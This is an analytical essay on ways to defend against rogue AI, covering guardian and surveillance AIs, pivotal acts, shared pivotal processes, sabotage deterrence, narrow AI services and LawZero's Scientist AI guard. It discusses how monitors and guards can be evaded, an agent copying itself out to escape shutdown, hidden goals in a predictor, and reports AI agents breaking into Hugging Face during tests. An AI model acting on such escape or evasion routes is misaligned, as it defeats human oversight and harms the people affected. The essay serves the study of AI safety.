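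One of their candidates gets its ability from vast stores of data and recorded solutions. They suggest that its many opaque neural networks would prevent it from improving itself, and that its enormous size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. The point about opacity now looks weak, because AI agents already do much of the work of developing their successors and can help train a better network without understanding the inner workings of an existing one. Opacity would also make it harder for people to check the guardian's goals.

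Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* goes further and removes general intelligence. Its "AI Police" would consist of narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, such as recognising faces or finding hidden connections in a large database. Turchin gives the example of New Orleans, where the police used Palantir's software to identify potential criminals by their social networks and then watched them more closely. The AI Police would look for people and companies doing banned AI research, using monitoring tools in every research centre capable of such work.

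A guardian AI could probably spot a large AI project. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. A data centre full of AI chips, for example, is expensive and uses a lot of electricity.

Smaller projects would be much harder to find, especially once better algorithms reduced the computing power they needed. The system would also need a definition of a dangerous project, but Goertzel and Pitt argued that no clear line separates narrow AI from general AI, so such a project may look like ordinary software development. A detector that had learned from past projects could easily miss a new method. A search for illegal laboratories would also have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were taking part in a well-known company's own tests.

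Even a very accurate detector could raise far more false alarms than real ones if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI Police screen 10 million computing projects a year, of which ten are dangerous. They catch 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag one harmless project in every 1,000. Investigators would then receive about 10,000 false alarms a year and about ten real ones. Telling them apart takes general judgement, which Turchin has deliberately left out of the machines, so people would have to do it, and in a hard takeoff they might have only days.

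If ten dangerous projects start each year and each has a 1% chance of slipping past the AI Police, the chance of catching them all is 90% over one year but only 37% over ten. To have a 90% chance of missing none in 200 years, the AI Police would need about a 99.995% chance of catching each project. One missed project might not end in catastrophe, but a guardian that works mainly by prevention may have no good way to deal with an AI that has already grown strong. The same arithmetic applies to Goertzel's guardian, though it might at least be able to fight back.

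Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that narrow systems could do this job for long. They argue that if people tried to live alongside general AIs, even a soft takeoff would eventually give those AIs great power, and humans and narrow AIs couldn't enforce the rules on them. Turchin could answer that his system would stop such AIs from existing. That answer was easier to defend in about 2018, when he wrote that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind. General-purpose systems have since advanced quickly, so the AI Police would have to start by removing or containing systems that companies already use.

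A guardian that can detect a rogue AI also needs the power to stop it. In Turchin's plan, one superpower, probably through its intelligence services, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, takes over the world and only then sets up the AI Police. He thinks such an advantage might last no more than a year. If the country overestimated its advantage, the attempt could start a world war. Turchin says he isn't recommending the plan and that there is "nothing good" about it, but he concludes it could be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence.

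### Who would control the guardian

Goertzel's version also has to gain power over the whole world. He sees two ways this could happen. The most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now, or one group could install the guardian without asking anyone else. Turchin and colleagues think a united world government might be necessary but is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions. They suggest countries might give up their sovereignty after a frightening accident, such as a computer virus that used AI to wreck infrastructure in many places. Most of the world might then join willingly and force the remaining states to comply.

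Whoever wrote the guardian's mandate would have enormous power, even if they never gave it another order. They would decide which technologies counted as threats and whose suggestions counted as thoughtful. For example, the guardian's duty to protect its own ability to function could plausibly include treating encryption as a threat, because private messages would make secret projects harder to find.

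The builders might secretly program the guardian to obey them alone. Goertzel first answers that this would endanger them, since anyone who suspected it might kidnap and torture them for the password. That is a weak deterrent, particularly if the builders work for a government with an army to protect them. His better answer is to develop the guardian through an open, international and democratic process. This would make a hidden override harder to insert, but it would also show rivals how to build a powerful AI.

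The system could also become corrupt later. Turchin warns that officials could use it for private profit, and that a world government with no rivals might become a permanent dictatorship. He also notes that highly centralised systems often have a blind spot at the centre. The people running the AI Police would have the data, computers and experts to build a dangerous AI, and nobody would be watching them. Turchin suggests that decentralised surveillance, in which everyone can see what everyone else is doing, might avoid this, though it would leave even less privacy.

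People would also resist surveillance on this scale. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Mark Walker's argument that people will sabotage mass surveillance if it violates their privacy too much. Walker proposed that the system automatically remove private details before passing on what it recorded. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this can't work well, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data.

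The guardian might also never leave. Richard Kennaway, another LessWrong commenter, compared it to Britain's income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax expires every year, and every year Parliament renews it. People who benefited from the guardian would have similar reasons to extend its term. Parliament can choose to let the tax lapse, but nobody could remove a guardian that refused to go, because it would control the robots and see every attempt to resist. The handover would depend entirely on whether its goals were still intact after two centuries. Goertzel sensibly wants people to get a feel for the guardian before they give it too much power, but a trial with limited power can't show what it would do once nobody could stop it.

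Some of these dangers come from giving one system both the surveillance and the robots. Shulman suggested a more modest role, which Sotala and Yampolskiy describe in their survey. Countries would let an AI inspector see everything, including their state secrets, but it could report only treaty violations. A country could then accept inspection without revealing its algorithms to a rival, which would remove one of the main obstacles to an agreed pause. The inspector would need no robots and no authority over anyone. Governments would still have to trust the inspector to report honestly and enforce the treaty themselves.

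## One limited AI used for one decisive act

An AI that did one job and then stopped would have to stay trustworthy only until it finished, rather than for 200 years like Goertzel's guardian. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the term "pivotal act" for a job that would greatly improve humanity's chances of surviving AI.

His usual example is an AI that designs tiny self-replicating machines, releases them into the open air and uses them to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky doesn't propose doing this. In a 2021 discussion of the example with AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said he had a different act in mind that would be easier to make safe, but he didn't name it. He uses melting GPUs as a stand-in because it would take an AI of roughly the right power and would be about as unacceptable to politicians as the act he has in mind.

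### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky described the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki about alignment. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he meant actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers now mostly use the term for an event that secures a win or makes one much more likely.

That definition covers more than stopping other projects. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times human speed, so they would do 27 years of thinking in a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have a large advantage over everyone else. The narrower sense matters most for a defender. In that sense, a pivotal act ends the danger of anyone else releasing a destructive AI.

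People also use the term for anything that delays AI by a few years or decades, and the post objects to this. Yudkowsky had expected people to stretch the term's meaning. Someone studying unemployment among lorry drivers, for example, could argue that less unemployment makes countries friendlier, which makes an AI arms race less likely. He wanted to exclude such arguments because they let people claim to be saving the world while doing easier work. One commenter on the post replied that a delay can be pivotal if people have a plan for using it, so a six-year delay would be enough if they could make AI safe in that time.

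Another commenter wanted to drop the term. He argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, and hardly ever with one heroic intervention. He also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. The reply was that advanced AI is new, so the lack of past examples is weak evidence about it. The power plant is a good model for one AI company that wants to be safe, but a weaker one for the whole world, where the layers also have to cover companies that don't want them.

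### MIRI's order of aims

MIRI (2017) set out what it considered the likeliest route to a good future, whoever ended up building the AI. It worked backwards from the outcome it wanted. In the order in which they would happen, the steps are:

1. Leading developers choose kinds of AI that people can understand and align.
2. A careful project gets far enough ahead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.
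3. It builds a "minimal aligned AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.
4. The AI carries out a small set of science and engineering tasks, which produce a technology that ends the immediate danger.
5. In the stable period that follows, people learn how to align fully autonomous AI and work out what future they want.

"Minimal" refers to the system's capabilities, though several readers took it to mean minimal effort on alignment. MIRI wanted developers to work as hard as they could on safety and to leave out every ability the job didn't need, since each extra ability is something else to align. The design should still fail safely if the system turns out much more capable than its developers intended. It would be better for the AI never to search for dangerous plans than to search and fail for lack of computing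 power.

Steps 3 and 4 may involve the same machine, because "task-directed" describes how it takes orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts such a system with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed AI carries out limited orders, each of which takes a bounded amount of effort. It can ask its users questions as it works, and they only have to specify one safe task rather than everything people value. According to the wiki, building one might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

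Using a limited AI for one decisive act also creates a temptation that a Sovereign mostly doesn't, because whoever can order the AI to melt the world's GPUs can give it other orders afterwards.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a discussion on the same page that waiting for human instructions adds little safety and a great burden, because people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He would let the AI predict what its users would say and act on that, since even a fairly inaccurate AI would predict that they wouldn't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI might search for a plan that would kill people but that they would approve by mistake. He thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious system that checks with its users. The burden on people seems a weaker objection for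 a pivotal act than for everyday use, because a project that needs one job done has time to check it slowly, provided that no rival is close to building a similar AI.

### The least dangerous thinking

A plan that looks harmless may need a more dangerous AI than one that looks terrifying. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky therefore recommends the plan that requires the least dangerous *thinking* from the AI, even if another plan has fewer risky-looking actions.

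Suppose one AI writes a speech that persuades every government to give up AI, while another builds machines that melt chips. Although the speech is only text, writing it would require a very detailed understanding of how to manipulate people. The second AI would need to know a great deal about chemistry but could know much less about human minds. Yudkowsky would rather risk the second kind, though he considers it lethally dangerous too.

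Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act could be to make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems might be safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, and that both are more dangerous subjects than tiny machines. If Yudkowsky is right, Carlsmith's plan to use AI for alignment research starts with one of the riskier jobs.

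Developers could also limit how the AI searches for plans. Letting it consider any means of achieving a goal, from any field, is dangerous. A safer design would usually search within one field. It would need permission to search more widely, and people would check the results before it continued.

Leaving an ability out completely is much harder. Yudkowsky compares this to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. The two skills have so much in common that training one produces the other. He thinks developers might be able to build a system that *refuses* to drive blue cars. A minimal AI would then have to rely partly on restricted goals, because restricting its capabilities would work only up to a point.

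### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky's strawberry task illustrates what he wants from such a system. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells, but not necessarily their molecules.

Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI has to be good enough at science to invent a way. It also has to use that ability only for this job and stop when it's done. A system that can do all this is both powerful and under control, which is what its builders would need before trusting it with a pivotal act.

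Getting such an AI to stop may be the hardest part. Suppose the AI is trying to maximize the probability that the strawberries match, and it is 99% sure that they do. Another round of measurements might make it 99.9% sure, and it could always do more after that, such as building better microscopes or guarding the plate against anyone who might disturb it. Its builders could tell it to stop at 99%, but they would also have to make sure that it didn't reach 99% by some extreme method. Whether they could express such a limit mathematically is a separate problem.

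The instruction to do "nothing else" also needs a boundary, because the AI has to get materials and energy from somewhere. Under one reasonable interpretation, people fill a room or a football stadium with everything the AI could need, and the AI must not steer events outside that space.

A pivotal act can't be confined to one place. Machines that melt GPUs would have to work in every country and leave everything else alone, which is why Yudkowsky thinks that act would take so much alignment work. The owners of the GPUs would also resist, while the strawberry test involves no opponent. An AI that passed the test would have shown that it could stop after an unopposed task, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would stop after a fight.

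### Why a gentle act may not be enough

Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to do serious harm would be much easier to trust but could not perform a pivotal act. The act would have to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and be something people can't already do without AI. He says that nobody has found a pivotal act that such a weak AI could perform and that there is no reason one should exist, because stopping everyone on Earth from building something takes a lot of power. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes planning pivotal acts, quotes this argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and agrees with it.

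The argument rules out relying on weakness to make the AI safe. It doesn't show that an AI strong enough for the act would be too strong to be safe, because good alignment could make a strong AI trustworthy. It also rests on a failure to find a decisive act that a weak AI could carry out, so one good example would refute it.

One candidate is an AI in a sealed box that only proves theorems. People choose the theorems in advance, a simple program checks each proof, and then they delete the proof so that it can't carry a hidden message. This is about as safe as an AI can be, but nobody knows of a theorem for which learning that it is provable would be enough to save the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if proving theorems were enough, it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

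AI could also improve public debate by answering bad arguments on social media. Yudkowsky thinks this would be nice but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so six months after that.

Making the world's computers far more secure is a stronger candidate. It would help a great deal against an AI that spreads by breaking into other people's machines, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But it wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous AI on its own computers, and that AI could still hire or trick people.

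Critch therefore imagines adding a way to shut such systems down by force. In his example of an "AI immune system", a secure internet includes a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

The detector may not be secure either. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that engineers can already build computers that are practically impossible to hack, by making the software unchangeable, accepting very few inputs and having three separate machines vote on every result. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI couldn't be that simple, because it would have to analyse huge amounts of data from unsafe computers and get frequent updates. An intruder could exploit the flexibility this requires. A rogue AI might stop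 the detector from raising an alarm until the AI had moved somewhere the pulses couldn't reach. The first commenter also suspected that a pulse device would in practice be an explosive warhead, so a false alarm could send a missile into another country.

The most plausible gentle acts depend on the consent of other powerful groups. Yudkowsky assumes that these groups don't want anyone to solve the problem. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted to stop, an AI inspector like the one Shulman suggested might be enough. That could save the world, though Yudkowsky probably wouldn't call it a pivotal act, since its success would depend mostly on the agreement between the governments.

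### How much time an act would buy

Yudkowsky expected that, in the best case, there would be between three months and two years when only a few groups had AGI. During this period, those groups could choose not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world, but afterward too many others would have it. The pivotal act has to happen before the period ends.

The effect also has to last. If an AI melted every GPU once and then stopped, factories could start making new ones. If it also destroyed the factories but missed 1% of the GPUs, and algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, the surviving chips could do as much as the original stock did after about four and a half years, or somewhat later if the chip shortage slowed research. To prevent rebuilding indefinitely, the machines would have to keep destroying chips, but then the AI would be much closer to Goertzel's guardian than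 to a tool that does one job.

A short delay could be enough for people who think very fast. Researchers running at 10,000 times human speed would do about 190 years of work in a week.

Even an act that permanently stopped every rival might not give people much time. If the coalition of governments that authorised it began to fall apart, or voters demanded that a more ambitious AI cure their diseases now, the people in charge might rush to launch such an AI before anyone had properly checked the goals they planned to give it. Internal pressure could therefore cut short MIRI's stable period even with no rivals left. This is a good reason to start working on those goals before the act.

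### How rivals would respond

A project that plans a pivotal act plans to interfere with everyone else's property, and others may find out. Critch argues that they would fear a mistake that destroys the world and would rush to perform their own pivotal act first. The project's chief executive would also have to employ people willing to cross borders and wreck other companies' equipment for the greater good, and might worry that one of them would eventually leave with a copy of the AI and use it to pursue a different idea of the greater good.

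Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that governments would also sabotage any project that seemed to be seeking control over the world. Like Aguirre, they think the project's AI would threaten rivals whether or not its builders could control it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

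The attacks would escalate if milder ones failed. A government could begin by spying on the developers, which might take only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. It could then secretly corrupt the AI's training, openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a project could protect itself by moving underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

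Secret attacks on a limited defensive AI may be worse than bombing it, which would just disable it. If a foreign agency quietly altered the AI's training, the AI might still work, but its builders couldn't be sure that its limits had survived.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will lead to a stalemate that delays superintelligence, which is one aim of a pivotal act. They recommend that governments agree on how each kind of attack would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors confirm that a site isn't training anything destabilising. The standoff would restrain a well-meaning project as much as a reckless one.

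This arrangement would become harder to maintain if AI research sped up. If research became ten times faster, a project would make what used to be two and a half years of progress in the three months a government might take to confirm its suspicions. The government would therefore be tempted to attack earlier, on weaker evidence, which could start a war. MIRI's governance team rated the risk of war under this kind of arrangement as high.

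### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every project means well, one may misjudge the act. Suppose a planned pivotal act would be a disaster, and each project that could perform it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If the projects judge independently and any one can act alone, the risk that one of them performs it grows quickly with the number of projects.

| Projects able to act | Chance that at least one acts by mistake |
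|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In effect, the most optimistic project makes the decision, so a group that finds it is the only one that wants to act has some reason to think it has made a mistake.

If five projects agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of the same disaster would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance to almost zero, but it would also block good acts. If the act would help and each project had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, all five would approve only 59% of the time, while a majority would approve about 99% of the time. These figures assume the projects make mistakes independently. If they had all read the same flawed safety research, a vote would help much less.

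The curse applies to sabotage too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if even one rival considers a project too risky. If five rivals each independently had a 10% chance of misjudging a safe project as too risky, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would want to attack it.

### Sharing the work among many institutions

Critch accepts that the world needs a large change of direction but doesn't want one company or one AI to impose it. He proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each do part of the work. In his immune system example, some companies might design the pulse devices while different governments decided whether to install them. No single project would then look like a threat to everyone else.

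A process like this would guard against individual misjudgement, since it would require persuading several groups. People could also learn from the first country's mistakes before the next one installed anything. It wouldn't make the devices less dangerous, and Critch doesn't promise that humanity would manage to coordinate.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's plan sounds less frightening mainly because it is vague. He says "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how drastic such an act would be. If Critch described how the world would deal with a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers, people could compare the two plans fairly.

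The shared process might also be too slow. If the world has between three months and two years after the first AGI, dozens of governments would have very little time to agree on what to build and then build it. Critch's supporters can answer that the process doesn't have to wait for AGI. Countries could start securing their computers and tracking AI chips now, whereas a project planning a pivotal act has to build its dangerous AI first. This is a good answer if governments are willing to start. Otherwise, the shared process faces the same deadline.

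### MIRI's change of view

In 2017, MIRI thought success would probably require a project with strong security, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good and a large lead. It didn't believe any existing project met all its conditions. That year MIRI also began a research programme to find kinds of AI that people could align, but it later admitted that the programme had largely failed. Since 2023 it has concentrated on policy, and its governance team now favours an international halt.

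Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was running MIRI in 2017, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. This argument also applies to careful developers who plan to use it only once.

This seems to conflict with what Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021, that people had to rely on AGI because there was apparently nothing humans could do alone to prevent the destruction of the world. An enforced halt would be something humans could do alone. But MIRI could have changed its recommendation without becoming more hopeful about politics. If the chance of aligning even a minimal AI seems close to zero, a halt can be the better bet even if governments will probably refuse it.

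*Humble Superintelligence* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence could well cause human extinction, but doesn't share their near-certainty, partly because people might be able to design it to be humble, cautious and "multilateral". An AI like that would presumably refuse to melt the world's GPUs on one company's orders. It would be safer than the AI in Yudkowsky's example, but it could help stop rogue AI only as part of something like Critch's shared process.

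## Narrow tools, predictors without goals, and AI built to hunt AI

People could defend themselves with AI that does narrow jobs on request, or with AI that only estimates how likely something is. Neither has to be an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. Builders would have less to fear from a system with no goals of its own, so the safety ceiling might be much higher for a tool than for a guardian like Goertzel's. RAND has also studied a much more aggressive kind of tool, which would spread through the world's computers after a rogue AI had escaped and crowd out or delete the rogue AI.

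### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) argues that people picture advanced AI too much like a human mind, as one system with its own goals. He looks instead at how engineers make AI and what users get from it. Research and development produces AI systems, and each system provides a service, such as translating a text. A translation system could become far better than any human translator, and draw on broad knowledge of the world, without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given.

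He calls the end point of this process "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do whatever a general AI could do, because one of them would help people build new services for tasks that nobody had automated. Agents would still exist, but as one kind of product among many.

Recursive self-improvement could happen in this world too, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks people could guide and monitor the process from outside the central research loop, so human oversight needn't slow it down.

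A defence made of services might use separate systems to find flaws in software, write repairs, test those repairs and look for signs of intruders. None would need the goal of protecting the world. Turchin's AI Police are also narrow, but Turchin wanted to avoid general ability altogether, while Drexler expects his services to become superintelligent as a group.

Drexler also argues that by the time self-modifying agents become easier to build, the world will probably already have superintelligent services, so a rogue agent would face strong defences from the start. This supports the case for limited defenders, but it depends on the services arriving first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that companies are building agents without waiting for those services.

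Drexler doesn't claim that services would be safe. They could help people commit crimes or build a dangerous agent. A service that finds software flaws so the owner can fix them could find the same flaws for a thief. He also says that researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. He thinks the approach makes the problem of controlling general AI agents easier but doesn't solve it.

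### How Scientist AI would block an action

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the name by contrasting a scientist, who tries to understand the world, with an agent, which tries to change it to get what it wants. LawZero wants its system to predict what agents will do, and what will result, without being an agent itself. It could then block harmful actions by another company's AI before they affect the outside world.

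*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail, starting with the training data. Today's chatbots learn by imitating human writing, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would treat most writing as evidence that somebody said something. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data would record who made the claim and when, and the system would have to work out separately whether it is true. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts from the start.

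The system also needs a model of the world, called the Explainer, that can propose explanations for what it sees. An inference engine, the Predictor, then estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely an outcome would be if that explanation were true. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, which is faster but more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar questions. Finally, a guard compares the chance of harm with and without a given action.

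Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's AI agent asks to copy a large set of files to an outside server. The Explainer proposes that the agent is making a routine backup, or that it is copying itself to a place where the company can't switch it off. The Predictor gives the backup a probability of 98% and the escape 2%. It puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1% if the copy is a backup and 30% if it is an escape. If the guard allows the copy, the overall chance of harm is

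0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 0.7%.

If the guard blocks it, the chance is 0.1%, the background risk.

The guard compares these figures as log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The guard blocks an action if

log-odds of harm if allowed − log-odds of harm if blocked ≥ *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that people choose. In the example, allowing the copy raises the odds of harm about sevenfold, which is a rise of 1.95 in the log-odds. If *α* is 0.5, which permits the odds to rise by up to about 65%, the guard blocks the copy, even though the most likely explanation by far is innocent.

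Now suppose the company's records contain an order for the backup, and the Predictor lowers the probability of an escape to 0.1%. The chance of harm if the guard allows the copy falls to 0.13%. That is only 0.26 above the baseline in log-odds, so the guard allows it.

Small risks can still add up. If the agent took 20 actions like that one, and each raised the odds by the same factor, the chance of harm would climb from 0.1% to about 16% without the guard blocking any of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a fixed limit on total risk over the whole period of use, but they leave the details to later work.

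A guard like this would also be less suited to an emergency. If harm were already 50% likely, the guard would allow an action that raised it to 60%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.41. The rule also depends on doing nothing being the cautious choice. For a chatbot, withholding an answer usually is cautious, but a defender may do more harm by waiting during an attack. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

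### What the safety case proves

The Predictor might develop goals of its own and give low estimates of harm for actions that serve them. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely if the developers train it correctly.

Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a condition they call "consequence invariance". Developers train it on a fixed set of data and score it only on how close its probabilities come to the ones that the data and its starting assumptions justify. They can't choose between two versions based on which one leads to better results in the world. If they record those results, they can use the record only as data for a later training run.

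Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of what consequence invariance rules out. A counter moves up or down one step at a time, and predicting "up" makes "up" more likely. A Predictor with a hidden goal of getting the counter to 10 would push it up whenever it was below 10. But up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes up at −5 must push down equally hard at 5. It therefore can't steer the counter to 10, though it could still steer it to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They require only the training process to treat the mirror images alike, since a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

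Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that using it, even behind the guard, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering at all. At every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

(This *C* is unrelated to the safety ceiling.) *R* comes from a thought experiment in which a huge number of untrained Predictors with random settings are grouped by their scores on the training objective. It is the share of dangerous Predictors in the group where that share is highest. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 100%, which would make the theorem useless.

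The proof is only a few lines long. Nearly all of the safety case depends on whether *R* and *C* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical messages. To let this happen, the guard would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20000.

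Bengio and colleagues warn that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. One false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share might then be closer to 1%. The theorem also uses the worst group, so a single group in which dangerous Predictors are common would spoil the result.

As for *C*, training doesn't reward the Predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but a neural network might still develop an internal goal-seeking process that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's reasoning or have to keep up a pattern of false estimates, which training penalises. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, so how to find out what an AI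 knows remains partly unsolved.

The paper also includes a simpler result for people who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest probabilities, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses those probabilities exactly. This result assumes that training converges and that an honest guard would keep the total risk low over the whole period of use.

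An honest guard can also be wrong. It judges harm from its data, so it might approve a new kind of attack that nothing in the data suggested was dangerous. The safety case doesn't cover such mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors working together. People must also define harm for the guard. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition in which a powerful AI couldn't find loopholes would arguably solve alignment on its own. They think the guard can work with an imperfect definition, partly because it can consider several interpretations and act cautiously.

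### What LawZero has built so far

The July 2026 safety case is a mathematical argument, and Bengio and colleagues leave the experiments to future work. They state what labelling the training data must achieve but don't provide a finished method. They also want to train the Predictor from scratch, because a model that had already learned to imitate people might retain human drives. Developers could get some early evidence more cheaply by retraining an existing language model with the new method.

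One proposed test of the theorem's assumptions is to train many Predictors from different random starting points, then search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. If researchers found many, *R* couldn't be small. Finding none would be mildly reassuring, but they might have missed some.

LawZero started with $30 million and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to show that the method worked and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. Canada and Germany have since given LawZero C$300 million for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system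 as one that Bengio's colleagues were building.

Bengio thinks the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so Scientist AI is limited in its goals but hardly at all in its capabilities. It can meet the condition for a safe defender only if LawZero is right that a system without goals stays trustworthy even when it is very capable.

### Agents that nobody sends through the guard

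A guard can block only the actions that somebody sends to it. LawZero wants to monitor the most advanced AI systems, but their developers would have to install the guard, and a criminal who runs a stolen model on rented servers won't do that. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without a guard. In Turchin and colleagues' terms, a guard is a local solution unless everyone adopts it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that confining an AI at its source does nothing to make other people's open-source AI safe.

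Suppose that 95% of the world's risky AI activity goes through guards, and that each guard prevents 99% of disasters. The remaining risk is then about 6% of the original. If LawZero improved the guard until it prevented 99.99%, the remaining risk would fall only to about 5%, because the unguarded systems would be as dangerous as before. Raising adoption from 95% to 99% with the original guard would instead cut the remaining risk to about 2%. These figures are optimistic, because the people who refuse a guard are probably the ones most likely to cause trouble.

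The guard could still help a lot for a few years. The first AI able to overpower humanity will probably come from one of the few companies with an enormous amount of computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be about four and a half years behind. If every leading company used a good guard, the world would have that long to prepare for AI from other developers, or less if AI sped up research.

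Making the guard universal would be much harder. Governments could require it by law, and chips could perhaps be designed not to run a model without it. But governments would then need much the same control over chips that Aguirre wants for his limits on computing power. Countries would still have to agree to this, though Scientist AI might make an agreement easier to accept because they could keep using advanced AI.

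### Why tools may turn into agents

Even developers who start with tools may switch to agents, because agents are more useful. A person has to read a tool's answer, decide what to do and then do it. If removing an intruder from a network takes 200 steps and a person needs five minutes to approve each one, the job takes about 17 hours. An agent that needs one second per step finishes in under four minutes. Companies and armies that let AI act alone will therefore have an advantage over those that don't.

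Agents may also learn faster than tools because they can choose which experiment to run or which document to read next, while a tool has to work with whatever people give it.

A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can write a loop that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action and repeats. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and LawZero is researching agents of its own. Someone who stole a powerful Predictor without its guard would have most of what they needed to build an agent.

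Drexler answers that people want services, and that a single general agent offers them nothing compelling that a range of services can't. He thinks competition gives companies little reason to let AI make strategic decisions. In the intruder example, the AI could carry out all 200 steps by itself while people decided which network to clean and when the job was finished.

This distinction is useful because the advantage of speed comes mostly from letting AI finish a task without interruption, which doesn't require letting it choose its own tasks. But companies have built general-purpose agents since Drexler wrote, and many customers evidently find them worth paying for. An agent with a bounded task can also choose a dangerous way to do it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked another company.

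Drexler's case is weakest in an emergency, when strategic decisions have to be fast too. If a rogue AI doubled its capability every day, it would be four times as capable by the time a committee had spent two days choosing a response. People could agree on the response in advance, and tools would be very helpful for that. Once the attack had begun, though, there would be strong pressure to let a defensive AI decide for itself.

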